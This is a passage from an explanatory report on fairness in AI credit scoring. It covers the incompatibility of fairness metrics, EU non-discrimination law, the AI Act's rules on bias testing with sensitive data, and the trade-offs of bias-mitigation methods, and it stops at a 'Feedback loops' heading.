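Chouldechova used an equivalent formula to analyse a dispute about COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. They could both be right, because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended. When reoffending rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool with equal predictive values must have unequal false positive or false negative rates.

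*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores. In lending terms, it considers three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 repay; people who repay have the same average score in both groups; and people who don't repay also have the same average score in both groups. No score can meet all three conditions unless the groups have equal repayment rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

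The reason is clear from the credit example. A calibrated score has an average equal to the group's repayment rate. Let g be the average score of good payers and b the average score of bad payers, in both groups. Then:

- Group A: 0.8 = 0.8g + 0.2b
- Group B: 0.6 = 0.6g + 0.4b

Subtracting one line from the other gives 0.2 = 0.2(g − b), so g − b must equal 1. Because scores run from 0 to 1, every good payer must score 1 and every bad payer 0. The argument does not depend on how the lender arrives at the scores, so the theorem also applies to scores that loan officers assign.

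*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the conflict to work on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s. It also proves that no finite list of metrics can certify a system as fair, because if the groups' data differ at all, some further metric will show a difference. This result is less damaging than it sounds, because the paper's definition of unfairness covers any statistical difference between the groups, including many that no court would care about.

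### How close a system can come

A system can come close to satisfying several metrics at once, but only within limits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can nearly meet all their conditions only if repayment rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, put a number on the conflict. They weight each gap by how many people it concerns and how mixed the groups are among them, and show that:

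weighted error-rate gaps + weighted predictive-value gaps = MSE × (group A's share of good payers − group A's share of bad payers)

Mean squared error (MSE) measures how inaccurate the predictions are, and for the credit scorer it is 0.099. Group A accounts for 84.2% of good payers and 66.7% of bad payers, a difference of 17.5 percentage points, so the total is 0.099 × 0.175, or about 0.017. The scorer has no error-rate gaps, so all of this comes from gaps in predictive value, among both approved and refused applicants.

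For a given set of applicants, only greater accuracy reduces the total. If the provider halved the scorer's errors, so that the scorer approved 95% of good payers and 10% of bad payers in both groups, the total would fall to about 0.010. The gap in PPV would shrink from 7.6 points to 4.0. But the gap in approval rates, which the identity does not cover, would grow from 14 points to 17, because decisions would match actual repayment more closely.

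The conflict is easier to manage if small gaps are allowed. Suppose a better model lowered group B's FPR from 20% to 15% and changed nothing else. Group B's PPV would rise to 90%, and the only gap in the table above 5 points would be the 16-point gap in approval rates. The model would therefore satisfy a rule that allowed 5-point gaps in error rates and PPV, although refusals would still be wrong much more often in group A.

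Elzayn and Goldin's total can be low even when the gaps are large, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. It also cannot detect errors in the recorded outcomes.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

EU non-discrimination law uses none of these formulas. As *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) explains, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than a person in a comparable situation on grounds of a protected characteristic. It requires no intent, and the law allows only a few exceptions. A scoring system that marked people down for their ethnic origin would be discriminating directly, whatever its metrics showed.

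Using a variable "inseparably linked" to a protected characteristic can also be direct discrimination. The EU's Court of Justice has treated pregnancy as inseparable from sex. It took a narrower view in *Jyske Finans*, where a lender had required an extra identity check from an EU citizen born outside the EU. The Court did not consider country of birth inseparable from ethnic origin.

Indirect discrimination is the more likely claim against a credit-scoring system. It occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a "particular disadvantage", unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. In *Kalliri*, for example, the Court found that a minimum height of 1.70 metres for police recruits disadvantaged far more women than men.

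Suppose group B is an ethnic minority and a refused applicant sues the bank. The applicant must first present enough evidence, with or without statistics, for the court to presume discrimination. The burden of proof then shifts to the bank. The approval rates help show whether group B is at a disadvantage, while the error rates are more useful for the bank's justification, since it could argue that the scorer works equally well for good payers in both groups. That defence would fail if a less discriminatory method could achieve the same aim, because the bank would then have to use that method. The scorer's own metrics cannot show whether such a method exists, so someone has to compare the scorer with the alternatives.

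The law also protects fewer characteristics than a computer scientist might test. For goods and services, the main equality directives cover only sex and racial or ethnic origin. Other EU laws, such as the Consumer Credit Directive, also have non-discrimination rules, and national law can go further. *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act* (Roy, Rizou and colleagues, 2025) reports that socio-economic status is not a protected ground in EU law, but ten member states protect a similar characteristic.

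### No fixed threshold

It is unclear how large a gap counts as a particular disadvantage. In *Seymour-Smith*, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had worked long enough to qualify for compensation on dismissal. The Court said this did not appear, on its face, to show that a considerably smaller percentage of women qualified. The credit scorer's gap is 14 points, compared with 8.5 in that case, but the Court has never set a legal limit.

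*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law. Under this rule, a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's is evidence of adverse impact. The scorer would just pass, since group B's rate of 62% is 81.6% of group A's 76%. But the same decisions look worse when measured by refusals, because the scorer refuses people in group B 58% more often than people in group A.

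European courts consider the context of a gap as well as its size. In *YS v NK*, a case about cuts to large pensions, the Advocate General, who advises the Court's judges, rejected the argument that the cuts put older men at a particular disadvantage, because any greater effect on men would reflect their higher earnings and better jobs. Weerts and colleagues infer that the law mainly targets measures that unjustifiably reinforce inequality. If so, a 14-point gap could matter more when group B is a poor minority than when it is a wealthy one.

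Evidence of unequal performance can shift the burden of proof even without a threshold. In 2022 a Dutch student complained that face-recognition software for online exams often failed, apparently because of the student's dark skin. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights presumed indirect discrimination, based on the student's experience and on research into such software. The university then had to prove that it had not broken the law.

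A metric is therefore useful for spotting a risk of discrimination but cannot establish whether a system discriminates unlawfully. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) notes that a court may find discrimination in a system that satisfies a metric, and may accept a disparity that has an objective justification.

### Whether Article 10 covers decisions as well as data

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to look for biases likely to lead to discrimination that this body of law prohibits. In *It's complicated*, Meding (2025) interprets this duty as covering inputs, so the usual metrics, which measure outputs, do not apply directly. Article 15(4) covers biased outputs, but only for systems that keep learning after release and whose outputs may become their future inputs. Meding concludes that ordinary non-discrimination law still governs the decisions of other high-risk systems.

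That reading of the text seems right, but a provider still cannot ignore outputs, because it can hardly tell whether a bias in its data is likely to lead to discrimination without looking at the trained model's decisions. Meding also notes that the Act's rules on technical documentation in Annex IV mention metrics for "potentially discriminatory impacts". A provider will probably have to calculate some output metrics to do the examination properly, though Article 10 does not specify which ones.

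### More than two groups or outcomes

So far the scorer has divided people into two groups and given them one of two answers, but real lenders often offer different terms. Suppose a bank gives 60% of group A a loan at the standard rate and 16% a loan at a higher rate, while the figures for group B are 30% and 32%. The approval rates are still 76% and 62%, but the gap in standard-rate loans is 30 percentage points.

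Grazioso and colleagues extend the metrics to such cases by calculating the gap for every outcome and every pair of groups, then reporting the largest. For selection rates, the formula is:

largest value of |P(outcome k given group a) − P(outcome k given group b)|

They compared this approach with the usual shortcut of testing one outcome against all the others combined. They used data on students who had dropped out, were still enrolled or had graduated, grouped by gender and international status. The largest gap in predictive value between groups was 0.63 with all three outcomes, but 0.23 for a model trained to separate dropouts from everyone else. The shortcut understated disparities by up to 0.4, and sometimes overstated them.

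Part of this problem comes from testing only one way of splitting the outcomes into two groups. In census data with three outcomes, the largest gap in selection rates between men and women was 0.32. When the model's predictions were tested by comparing the worst-affected outcome with the other two, the gap was also 0.32, but another split gave only 0.05. An auditor who tried every split and reported the largest gap would have found the full disparity, but a provider that tried only one could miss it. Grazioso and colleagues think testing a single split might still formally satisfy Article 10, which does not say how to divide the outcomes.

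Combining protected characteristics can reveal disparities that separate tests miss. Suppose ethnic groups A and B are the same size, and each is half women and half men. A system approves 90% of women and 50% of men in group A, but 50% of women and 90% of men in group B. Women, men, group A and group B all have an approval rate of 70%, so separate tests for sex and ethnic origin show no disparity. Kearns and colleagues call this "fairness gerrymandering".

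The remedy is to test the combined groups, but many of them are small, so the measured gaps are uncertain and the largest of many can easily result from sampling error. Even if the gap for the women in group B is real, they might struggle to win a case, because the Court held in *Parris* that a rule could not discriminate through the combined effect of age and sexual orientation if it did not discriminate on either ground alone. A provider still has reason to examine their results, because Article 10 also covers biases that harm fundamental rights.

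The incompatibility theorem also may not hold when the outcome can take more than two values. Elzayn and Goldin construct an example with a continuous outcome in which an imperfect score satisfies both calibration and balance across groups, even though the groups' average outcomes differ. The example depends on restrictive conditions, so a lender that predicts how much of a loan someone will repay may still be unable to satisfy both.

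### Should the law choose a metric?

Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, argue that the Act's failure to specify fairness metrics creates a liability risk that would deter investment. The credit scorer's provider, for example, could choose equal error rates in good faith, document the choice, and later face a court that gives more weight to the 14-point approval gap. Teodorescu and colleagues propose industry standards and a public platform on which companies would report several metrics every year. That would make systems easier to compare, but providers would still need to know which gaps were acceptable, since the incompatibility theorem means they usually could not eliminate them all.

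Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, defend the law's lack of a numerical threshold for discrimination. They argue that legislators left the tests open on purpose, because the seriousness of a disparity depends on the harm, the group affected and the history behind it. In their view, writing a threshold into software would let developers make a decision that belongs to judges. They concede that this flexibility also lets a company pick whichever metric makes its system look best.

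As a compromise, they propose a standard baseline measure to use as evidence, without fixing what result counts as discrimination. The measure, conditional demographic disparity, compares outcomes among people who are alike in some relevant respect. Suppose the scorer approves 80% of applicants with high incomes and 40% of those with low incomes, whichever group they belong to. If 90% of group A and 55% of group B have high incomes, the overall approval rates are 76% for A and 62% for B, but within each income band the two groups have the same rate.

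That clears the bank only if income is a legitimate reason for the difference rather than a proxy that hides discrimination, and the calculation cannot determine which it is. Wachter and colleagues' case against a single legal threshold is the stronger one. Any threshold strict enough to catch unjustified gaps would also prohibit some justified ones, and under the four-fifths rule the result can depend on whether one counts approvals or refusals.

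Teodorescu and colleagues are right that this leaves providers exposed. A European standard on bias, still in draft, could specify which metrics they must report, but a court could still reject the result. The safest course for the credit scorer's provider is to report approval rates, predictive values and estimated error rates for each group, explain which of these it prioritized, and keep the results of the models it rejected. This would give it evidence for a justification, but it still could not know in advance whether 14 points is too much.

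## Using sensitive data to look for bias

Comparing approval rates requires knowing which applicants belong to group A and which to group B. The bank probably has a record of which applicants are men and which are women. But if group B is an ethnic or religious minority, the bank probably has no record of who belongs to it, and the GDPR generally forbids the bank from creating one.

The ban covers "special categories" of data, which the GDPR lists. The EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, which now makes an exception for bias testing, uses the same list. It includes data about a person's race or ethnicity, health, genes, sex life, sexual orientation, religious or philosophical beliefs, political views and union membership, plus biometric data used to identify someone. Sex and age are not on the list, so a bank can test for bias against women or older applicants under the GDPR's ordinary rules, which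 still require a legal basis and limit the data to what the test needs. But the bank needs an exception to compare older women of different ethnic origins.

The GDPR allows the processing of sensitive data with explicit consent, but people must be free to refuse, and someone applying for a loan may suspect that refusing will count against them. Van Bekkum explains in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (2024) that the other possible exceptions require an EU or national law, and knew of no national law in Europe that allowed the use of such data for this purpose. The original AI Act added an exception in Article 10(5), but only for providers of high-risk systems. In July 2026 the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaced that paragraph with the broader Article 4a. The new article already applies, so providers can start testing for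 bias before their duties begin in December 2027.

### What Article 4a allows

Under paragraph 1, providers of high-risk systems may "exceptionally" process special categories of data, but only to the extent "strictly necessary" to find and correct the biases that Article 10 requires them to look for. Van Bekkum interprets "strictly necessary" through the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. The Court rejects a measure if a less intrusive one would also work, and it expects a precisely defined purpose. A general wish to make the credit scorer fairer would be unlikely to meet this standard. The provider would have to name the suspected bias, for example that the bank records late payments more strictly for one ethnic group, and use only a sample of borrowers if that is enough.

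It must also meet all six conditions in the paragraph.

| Condition | What it could mean for the credit scorer |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively | Guessing ethnic origin from surnames would give too unreliable a result |
| (b) Technical limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures | Codes replace names, and the marketing department's software cannot read the file |
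| (c) Strict, documented control of access | A log shows everyone who opened the file |
| (d) No transfer to other parties, and no access by them | The provider does not pass applicants' ethnic origin to another company |
| (e) Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | The provider sets an end date before it starts |
| (f) Written reasons why the processing was strictly necessary and other data would not do | The provider keeps the reasoning behind (a) on file |

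For condition (f), *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests recording a statistical analysis showing that the provider could not reliably detect the bias without sensitive data. This is sensible, but a provider with no sensitive data yet would have to base the analysis on other people's studies or on simulations.

Paragraph 2 extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The processing must again be strictly necessary, all six conditions apply, and the bias must be one of the harmful kinds that Article 10 covers. The paragraph explicitly creates no obligation to test for bias.

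The extension fixes two weaknesses that van Bekkum had found in Article 10(5). The old exception did not cover systems outside the high-risk class, such as a Dutch dating app whose developer had been told by the authorities to correct a discriminatory algorithm. It also covered only the data sets used in development, not checks on a system's decisions in use. A bank that deploys the credit scorer can now run such a check. Oddly, the scorer's provider may not be able to, because paragraph 2 leaves out providers of high-risk systems and paragraph 1 still limits their use of the exception to the data duties in Article 10.

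### Criticism of the exception

The European Commission's draft of Article 4a was looser than the final text. It required the processing to be "necessary" in paragraph 1 and "necessary and proportionate" in paragraph 2, without the word "strictly". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, responded in January 2026 in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*. They supported the extension in principle, partly because undetected bias can put more people at risk than the testing does. But they wanted strict necessity restored and paragraph 2 limited to systems whose bias could do sufficiently serious harm. They also asked for examples of such systems and complained that the draft left it unclear whether paragraph 2 created a duty.

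The European Parliament and Council accepted most of this. They restored strict necessity in both paragraphs and added the sentence saying that there is no obligation. Recital 9 justifies the extension on the grounds that harmful bias can also come from what deployers do and from systems outside the high-risk class. Its example is a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences and excludes some groups. The Parliament and Council only partly accepted the point about seriousness, since paragraph 2 lists kinds of harm but sets no minimum severity.

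The sentence about obligation also makes it harder for a bank to find a legal basis for testing. To process sensitive data, an organisation needs an ordinary legal basis under the GDPR as well as an exception to the ban. Van Bekkum considers a legal obligation the most plausible basis for a provider, which must examine its data under Article 10. A bank testing under paragraph 2 has no such obligation. It could claim a legitimate interest in preventing discrimination, but it would then have to inform applicants and let them object. If many did, the remaining data might no longer be representative.

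Legal scholars disagree about whether the conditions are too loose or too tight. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), discussing the proposed Act, warns that vague conditions let providers interpret the law in their own favour, at the expense of data protection. Van Bekkum expects providers to struggle with strict necessity because the Act does not specify which biases they must remove. Both could be right, because a careless provider might read the permission generously while a cautious one decides not to test at all. The Commission and the Board are preparing joint guidelines covering bias detection. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in 2026 that they could adopt the final version by the end of the year.

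*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects that the exception assumes a provider will use sensitive data briefly to measure bias and then delete it, whereas some systems need continual checks. A provider that retrains a credit scorer every year has a milder version of this problem. After each correction, it would have to delete its records of ethnic origin and collect them again for the next model.

### Guessing group membership from names and places

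Under condition (a), a provider may not use sensitive data if other data would reveal the bias effectively, so the quality of the alternatives affects whether using sensitive data is legal.

American lenders and regulators often estimate a person's race from surname and address, because US law generally bars lenders from asking, except for mortgages. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, set out the usual formula, known as BISG. With two groups, it is:

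P(B given surname and area) = P(B given surname) × P(area given B) / [P(B given surname) × P(area given B) + P(A given surname) × P(area given A)]

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group B and the other 40% to group A. An applicant with that surname lives in a district that is home to 1% of all group B members and 0.2% of all group A members. The probability that the applicant belongs to group B is 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.0008), or about 88%.

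Even a method that usually identifies people's group correctly can distort the measured gap. Suppose it recognises 80% of group B and mistakes 5% of group A for group B, so that 92% of its labels are correct. If the mislabelled people are typical of their own groups, the measured gap shrinks because each labelled group contains members of both. But if the mislabelled members of group B live in richer districts, where the scorer approves 80% of them, and the mislabelled members of group A live in poorer ones, where it approves 50%, the measured gap grows.

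| | Approved in "group A" | Approved in "group B" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True membership | 76% | 62% | 14 points |
| Inferred, mislabelled people typical | 75.3% | 64.8% | 10.5 points |
| Inferred, errors follow wealth | 77.5% | 56% | 21.5 points |

Xin and colleagues compared inferred with self-reported race, using voter records and car insurance premiums from North Carolina, and found that using inferred race can exaggerate or understate disparities. Among the earlier studies they review, two on mortgages found that it exaggerated disparities, and a later one on loan approvals found that it understated them. The result can also depend heavily on an arbitrary choice, such as whether to count someone as a member of a group at 50% or 80% probability.

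An analyst can avoid that choice by using the probabilities as weights, counting the applicant above as 0.88 of a person in group B. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn does this when it tests its ranking systems in the United States. But weighting does not remove the error that arises when mistakes in the probabilities are correlated with income or creditworthiness. Research cited by Xin and colleagues shows that an analyst who has only inferred group membership can generally calculate only a range for the disparity.

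A more basic problem in Europe is that the method needs official tables of surnames by race, but France and many other European countries do not collect racial statistics, according to *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026). Researchers in France have used the parents' country of origin instead, but this is a rough substitute, and the Court of Justice has said that no single criterion can determine ethnic origin.

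The scorer's provider therefore has a good argument that inference fails condition (a)'s test of effectiveness. It is also doubtful whether inference avoids the ban, since an estimate of someone's ethnic origin is arguably sensitive data itself.

### Synthetic and anonymised data

Synthetic data are artificial records that a program generates to resemble real ones. The provider would fit the program to data on real applicants, including their ethnic origin, and then measure the approval gap among the synthetic applicants. Van Bekkum points out that the program must learn from a representative sample of real sensitive data, so the provider may need the exception to create the data that were supposed to make it unnecessary.

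The error in the measured gap depends on how accurately the program has reproduced the link between ethnic origin and the other data in the file, which the provider can check only against real records. The program also cannot add information. If it was trained on 50 people from group B, it could generate 2,000 more records, but the approval rate would still have the 13-point margin of error of a sample of 50. Synthetic data are more useful for sharing a file safely once somebody has collected the real data.

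Anonymised statistics are useful for testing for bias if they cover the people the system assesses. Van Bekkum discusses a Dutch agency that used type of education, age and distance from the parents' home to select students for fraud checks. Public figures on ethnic origin by postcode probably didn't help test for bias, because they covered the general population rather than the students who received grants. A national statistics office might be able to produce more useful figures by, for example, matching a bank's applicants to its own records and returning only the approval rate for each group. Van Bekkum reads the exception as allowing providers to receive such anonymised data.

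### Encrypted computation

Encrypted data does not count as "other data" under condition (a), because the calculation still uses people's real characteristics. Encryption is a way to meet the security conditions, and calculations on encrypted data can be very accurate.

*Co-designing for Compliance* describes a system for job applications in which an independent organisation, such as a research centre, asks candidates about their ethnic origin. Applied to the credit scorer, it would work like this:

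1. After the decision, the applicant goes to the organisation's web page and may state their ethnic origin. Suppose the code for group B is 2.
2. The organisation draws a random number, say 731. It sends 733 to the bank, keeps −731, and deletes the original answer. The two numbers add up to 2, but neither reveals anything alone.
3. For applicants who decline, it creates similar numbers from a dummy code, so the bank cannot tell who answered.
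4. The bank's and the organisation's computers jointly calculate the approval rate for each group without either side seeing an individual's answer.

In a test on synthetic data, the encrypted results differed from ordinary calculation by about one part in a billion on average. A run covering 1,778,532 applications on a European recruitment platform took about 46 minutes. The privacy guarantee holds only if the two parties follow the procedure and do not secretly combine their numbers.

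The design relies on consent instead of the AI Act's exception, which at the time did not cover systems in use. A bank that wanted to rely on Article 4a might have difficulty meeting condition (d), which forbids access by other parties. The bank could argue that an organisation holding a meaningless number has no access to anyone's ethnic origin, but that organisation briefly sees the answer at the start. Osoba and colleagues use no outside organisations. At LinkedIn, one team holds the estimates of race, another holds the ranking results, and the company decrypts only the totals.

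### Data that nobody collected

Article 4a permits the processing of sensitive data, but if the data were never collected, someone has to ask people for them, and most may not answer. Osoba and colleagues report that about 6% of LinkedIn's American members have stated their race or ethnicity in its voluntary survey. At that rate, the bank would hear from 120 of its 2,000 applicants in group B, giving a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

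The larger danger is that the people who answer are unrepresentative. Suppose 8% of group B's approved applicants reply, but only 3% of its refused applicants do. Group B's approval rate in the survey would be 81%, well above the true 62%, and if group A's replies were representative, group B would appear to be favoured. Applicants can consent more freely if the bank asks after the decision, but the decision can then influence who replies.

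LinkedIn tried to correct for this by adjusting its survey results statistically. The adjusted estimates showed the right direction of bias, but the company could not reliably establish its size. It now combines the survey with estimates from names and addresses, after changing some survey answers at random so that nobody can be sure what any individual said. With six categories, an answer stays unchanged with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 5), where a smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 2, about 60% of answers would stay unchanged. Analysts can correct for the known rate of changes, but the resulting estimates have a wider margin of error.

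The credit scorer's provider must examine its data for bias, but only the bank deals with the applicants. Article 4a does not require the bank to test for bias, and if the bank collects applicants' ethnic origin under that article, condition (d) appears to stop it from giving the records to the provider. Van Bekkum proposes requiring providers and deployers to cooperate. Until then, the bank could run the test itself and send the provider only the totals. If approval rates were 76% and 62% for two groups, the provider would see the gap but might still need individual records to correct the training data.

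## Reducing bias once it is found

Suppose the provider of the credit scorer has traced part of the 14-point gap in approval rates to a bias in its data. Article 10(2)(g) of the AI Act then requires "appropriate measures" against that bias. Computer scientists have developed dozens of methods for narrowing such gaps. These methods change the training data, the training objective, or the cut-off score used to make decisions.

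### Changing the data

Reweighing, which Kamiran and Calders described in 2012, keeps every record but makes some count more than others in training. Each record gets this weight:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the actual share. Suppose the provider knows the outcomes of all 10,000 applicants, 76% of whom repay. If repayment were unrelated to group, good payers in group B would make up 0.2 × 0.76 = 15.2% of the file. They actually make up 12%, so each gets a weight of 0.152 / 0.12, or about 1.27.

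| | Actual share | Share if unrelated | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B, repaid | 12% | 15.2% | 1.27 | 1,520 |
| Group B, defaulted | 8% | 4.8% | 0.6 | 480 |
| Group A, repaid | 64% | 60.8% | 0.95 | 6,080 |
| Group A, defaulted | 16% | 19.2% | 1.2 | 1,920 |

In the weighted file, 76% of each group repays, so a postcode that only indicates someone's group no longer helps to predict default. The provider needs to know each past borrower's group, but the bank does not have to ask new applicants for theirs.

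If the original rates of 80% and 60% were accurate, though, the weighted file is wrong. Suppose two applicants each have a 70% chance of repaying, and proxies let the model recognise their groups perfectly. After reweighing, the model would score the applicant from group A at about 65% and the one from group B at about 83%. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Neutrality Fallacy* that sampling groups differently can distort scores in this way.

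### Changing the training objective

A model learns by minimising a loss, a number that measures how bad its predictions are. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes methods that add a fairness penalty to the loss. A simple version is:

loss = error rate + λ × |approval rate in group A − approval rate in group B|

The provider chooses λ, which sets how much accuracy it will give up for a smaller gap. The credit scorer makes 1,240 wrong decisions on 10,000 applicants, an error rate of 0.124, and its gap is 0.14. Suppose a second model has an error rate of 0.134 and a gap of 0.05. With λ = 0.05, the loss is 0.131 for the original scorer and 0.1365 for the second model, so training favours the original. With λ = 0.2, the losses are 0.152 and 0.144, so training favours the second model. Real training adjusts a model in many small steps and usually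 penalises the gap in average scores, which changes more smoothly than the gap in approvals.

The choice of penalty matters as much as its size. A penalty on differences in error rates between groups would leave the credit scorer unchanged, because its error rates are the same for each group. Another method, adversarial debiasing, trains a second model to predict each person's group from the first model's output, and penalises the first model when those predictions are correct. All these methods require access to the training process, which a bank that bought its scorer probably lacks.

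### Changing the cut-off

The bank can change the cut-off without retraining the model. Suppose it approves everyone who scores at least 0.5. To equalise approval rates, it could lower the cut-off for group B to 0.2 and approve 280 more people. If their scores average 0.3 and are accurate, 84 of them would repay and 196 would default.

Alternatively, the bank could raise the cut-off for group A to 0.9 and refuse 1,120 more people. If their scores average 0.8, 896 of them would have repaid.

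| | Same cut-off | Lower for group B | Higher for group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 76% | 76% | 62% |
| Approved in group B | 62% | 76% | 62% |
| Good payers refused, A and B | 640 and 120 | 640 and 36 | 1,536 and 120 |
| Bad payers approved, A and B | 320 and 160 | 320 and 356 | 96 and 160 |
| Correct decisions | 87.6% | 86.5% | 80.9% |

Lowering the cut-off for group B or raising it for group A closes the approval gap completely. Lowering it helps 84 good payers in group B, but the bank also takes on 196 bad loans, and the borrowers who default may end up worse off than if the bank had refused them. Raising the cut-off for group A helps nobody in group B. A provider that reports only the gap hides these different effects.

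### How well the methods work

In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods on five data sets about income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and healthcare. They used four types of model and ran every test 20 times. The table shows the average results of three widely used methods over the 32 tests that involved a single protected characteristic.

| | Favourable decisions, advantaged group | Favourable decisions, disadvantaged group | True positive rate, advantaged group | True positive rate, disadvantaged group |
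|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 48.9% | 34.8% | 70.4% | 60.5% |
| Reweighing | 44.6% | 38.5% | 64.6% | 66.1% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 46.2% | 35.4% | 65.4% | 64.9% |
| Adjusting outputs to equalise error rates | 46.5% | 39.2% | 66.0% | 63.1% |

Reweighing cut the gap in favourable decisions from 14.1 points to 6.1. Slightly more than half of that reduction came from fewer favourable decisions for the advantaged group, as did most of the reduction from adversarial debiasing. These are gaps between averages, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. Chen and colleagues call this pattern of reductions zero-sum. Earlier studies of image and language models found methods that narrowed gaps by lowering performance for everyone, which is worse.

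Chen and colleagues then applied the strongest method, MirrorFair, to the disadvantaged group alone, so the advantaged group kept its original decisions. MirrorFair combines a model trained on the original data with one trained on an altered copy. Compared with applying it to both groups, accuracy was about the same in 28 of 32 tests, but the gap between the groups' rates of favourable decisions was significantly larger in 16. When they instead gave the disadvantaged group its own cut-off to equalise those rates, accuracy was worse than with MirrorFair in 24 tests.

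In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) trained 5,440 models across 136 combinations of data set and protected characteristics to compare seven methods of reducing bias with an ordinary model. Many of the changes in fairness and accuracy were no larger than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and larger gains in fairness often came with lower accuracy. Rankings varied a great deal and no method was consistently best, although *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* describes changes to the training objective as typically giving the best trade-off. A provider therefore has to test several methods on its own data.

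Adjusting cut-offs can have large effects, as *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* found in eight evaluations. In predictions of who would pass the American bar exam, the adjustment cut the gap between racial groups from about 34 points to 1, but accuracy fell by 1 point for one type of model and 16 points for another. In farm lending, where the gap between types of business was already below 1 point, the adjustment widened it to as much as 3 points.

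The same study used data from Lending Club, an American online lender. Before the adjustment, one model flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter. Afterwards the rates were almost equal, but the model flagged about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4%, although only 20% of borrowers had defaulted. A lender could therefore have reported near-perfect parity for a model that it could hardly use. Part of the increase in flagging, and of the accuracy costs above, may come from the software's method of choosing cut-offs, which also gave equal weight to accuracy on defaulters and on non-defaulters.

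### Whether the gains last

Reductions in bias can disappear on new data if the provider chooses cut-offs using records the model was trained on. In predictions of school performance, one model's gap between boys and girls rose from 23.5 points to 36.3 after the cut-offs were chosen this way. When the researcher chose them using records the model had not seen, the gap fell to 0.7 points.

The choice of training sample can also affect a model's measured fairness. In *From Fragile to Certified* (2025), researchers trained 10,000 models, each on a separate sample of 1,000 records from data on home equity credit lines, and found that measured fairness varied widely.

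Changes in the economy can reopen a gap even if the model stays the same. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that equal error rates stay equal when each group's repayment rate changes, provided the characteristics of good and bad payers within each group do not change. Other metrics, such as the gap in approval rates, can still change. If a recession cut group B's repayment rate from 60% to 50%, the credit scorer would still approve 90% of good payers and 20% of bad ones, but its approval rate for group B would fall from 62% to 55%. The gap with group A would grow from 14 points to 21. In a credit-scoring experiment with a simulated recession, *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) found that recalibrating the model for each group reduced disparity by an average of 2.6 points.

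A method that helps one disadvantaged group may do little for another. Chen and colleagues also combined pairs of characteristics, such as sex and race, to form four groups. The share of favourable decisions for the least advantaged group rose significantly in 57 of 84 tests and fell in 4. For the second most advantaged group, it rose in 23 tests and fell in 25.

Making decisions equal across groups also does not guarantee equal recourse, meaning the changes a refused applicant would have to make to get approved. Two refused applicants may still have to make very different changes. In *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026), reweighing the home equity data equalised the approval rates of good payers, where one group's rate had been 1.33 times the other's. But across the study's credit data sets, such improvements did not reliably reduce differences in recourse.

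### Does fairness always cost accuracy?

If the records are accurate, bringing groups' approval rates closer together usually reduces accuracy somewhat, as it did in the cut-off example, but the loss can be small. In *BiasGuard* (2025), which promotes a rival method, adjusting cut-offs reduced accuracy by only 0.63%.

If the records are biased, a model that scores lower when tested against them may make better decisions. Suppose 1,600 of the 2,000 people in group B would repay, but the bank wrongly recorded 400 of them as bad payers. A model that reproduced the records would score 100% on the test, but only 80% of its decisions would be right. A model that approved only the 1,600 good payers would score 80%, even though all its decisions would be right.

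Equalising approval rates would not by itself produce that better model. Suppose the bank instead approved 400 people at random from the 800 whom the first model refused. Half would be good payers, so the bank would correct 200 mistakes and make 200 new ones, leaving accuracy at 80%. To improve accuracy when the records are biased, the provider has to find out which labels are wrong or get a better measure of repayment. Benchmarks that score models against recorded outcomes cannot detect such gains, so they overstate how much accuracy is lost by making a model fairer wherever those outcomes are biased.

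### Feedback loops

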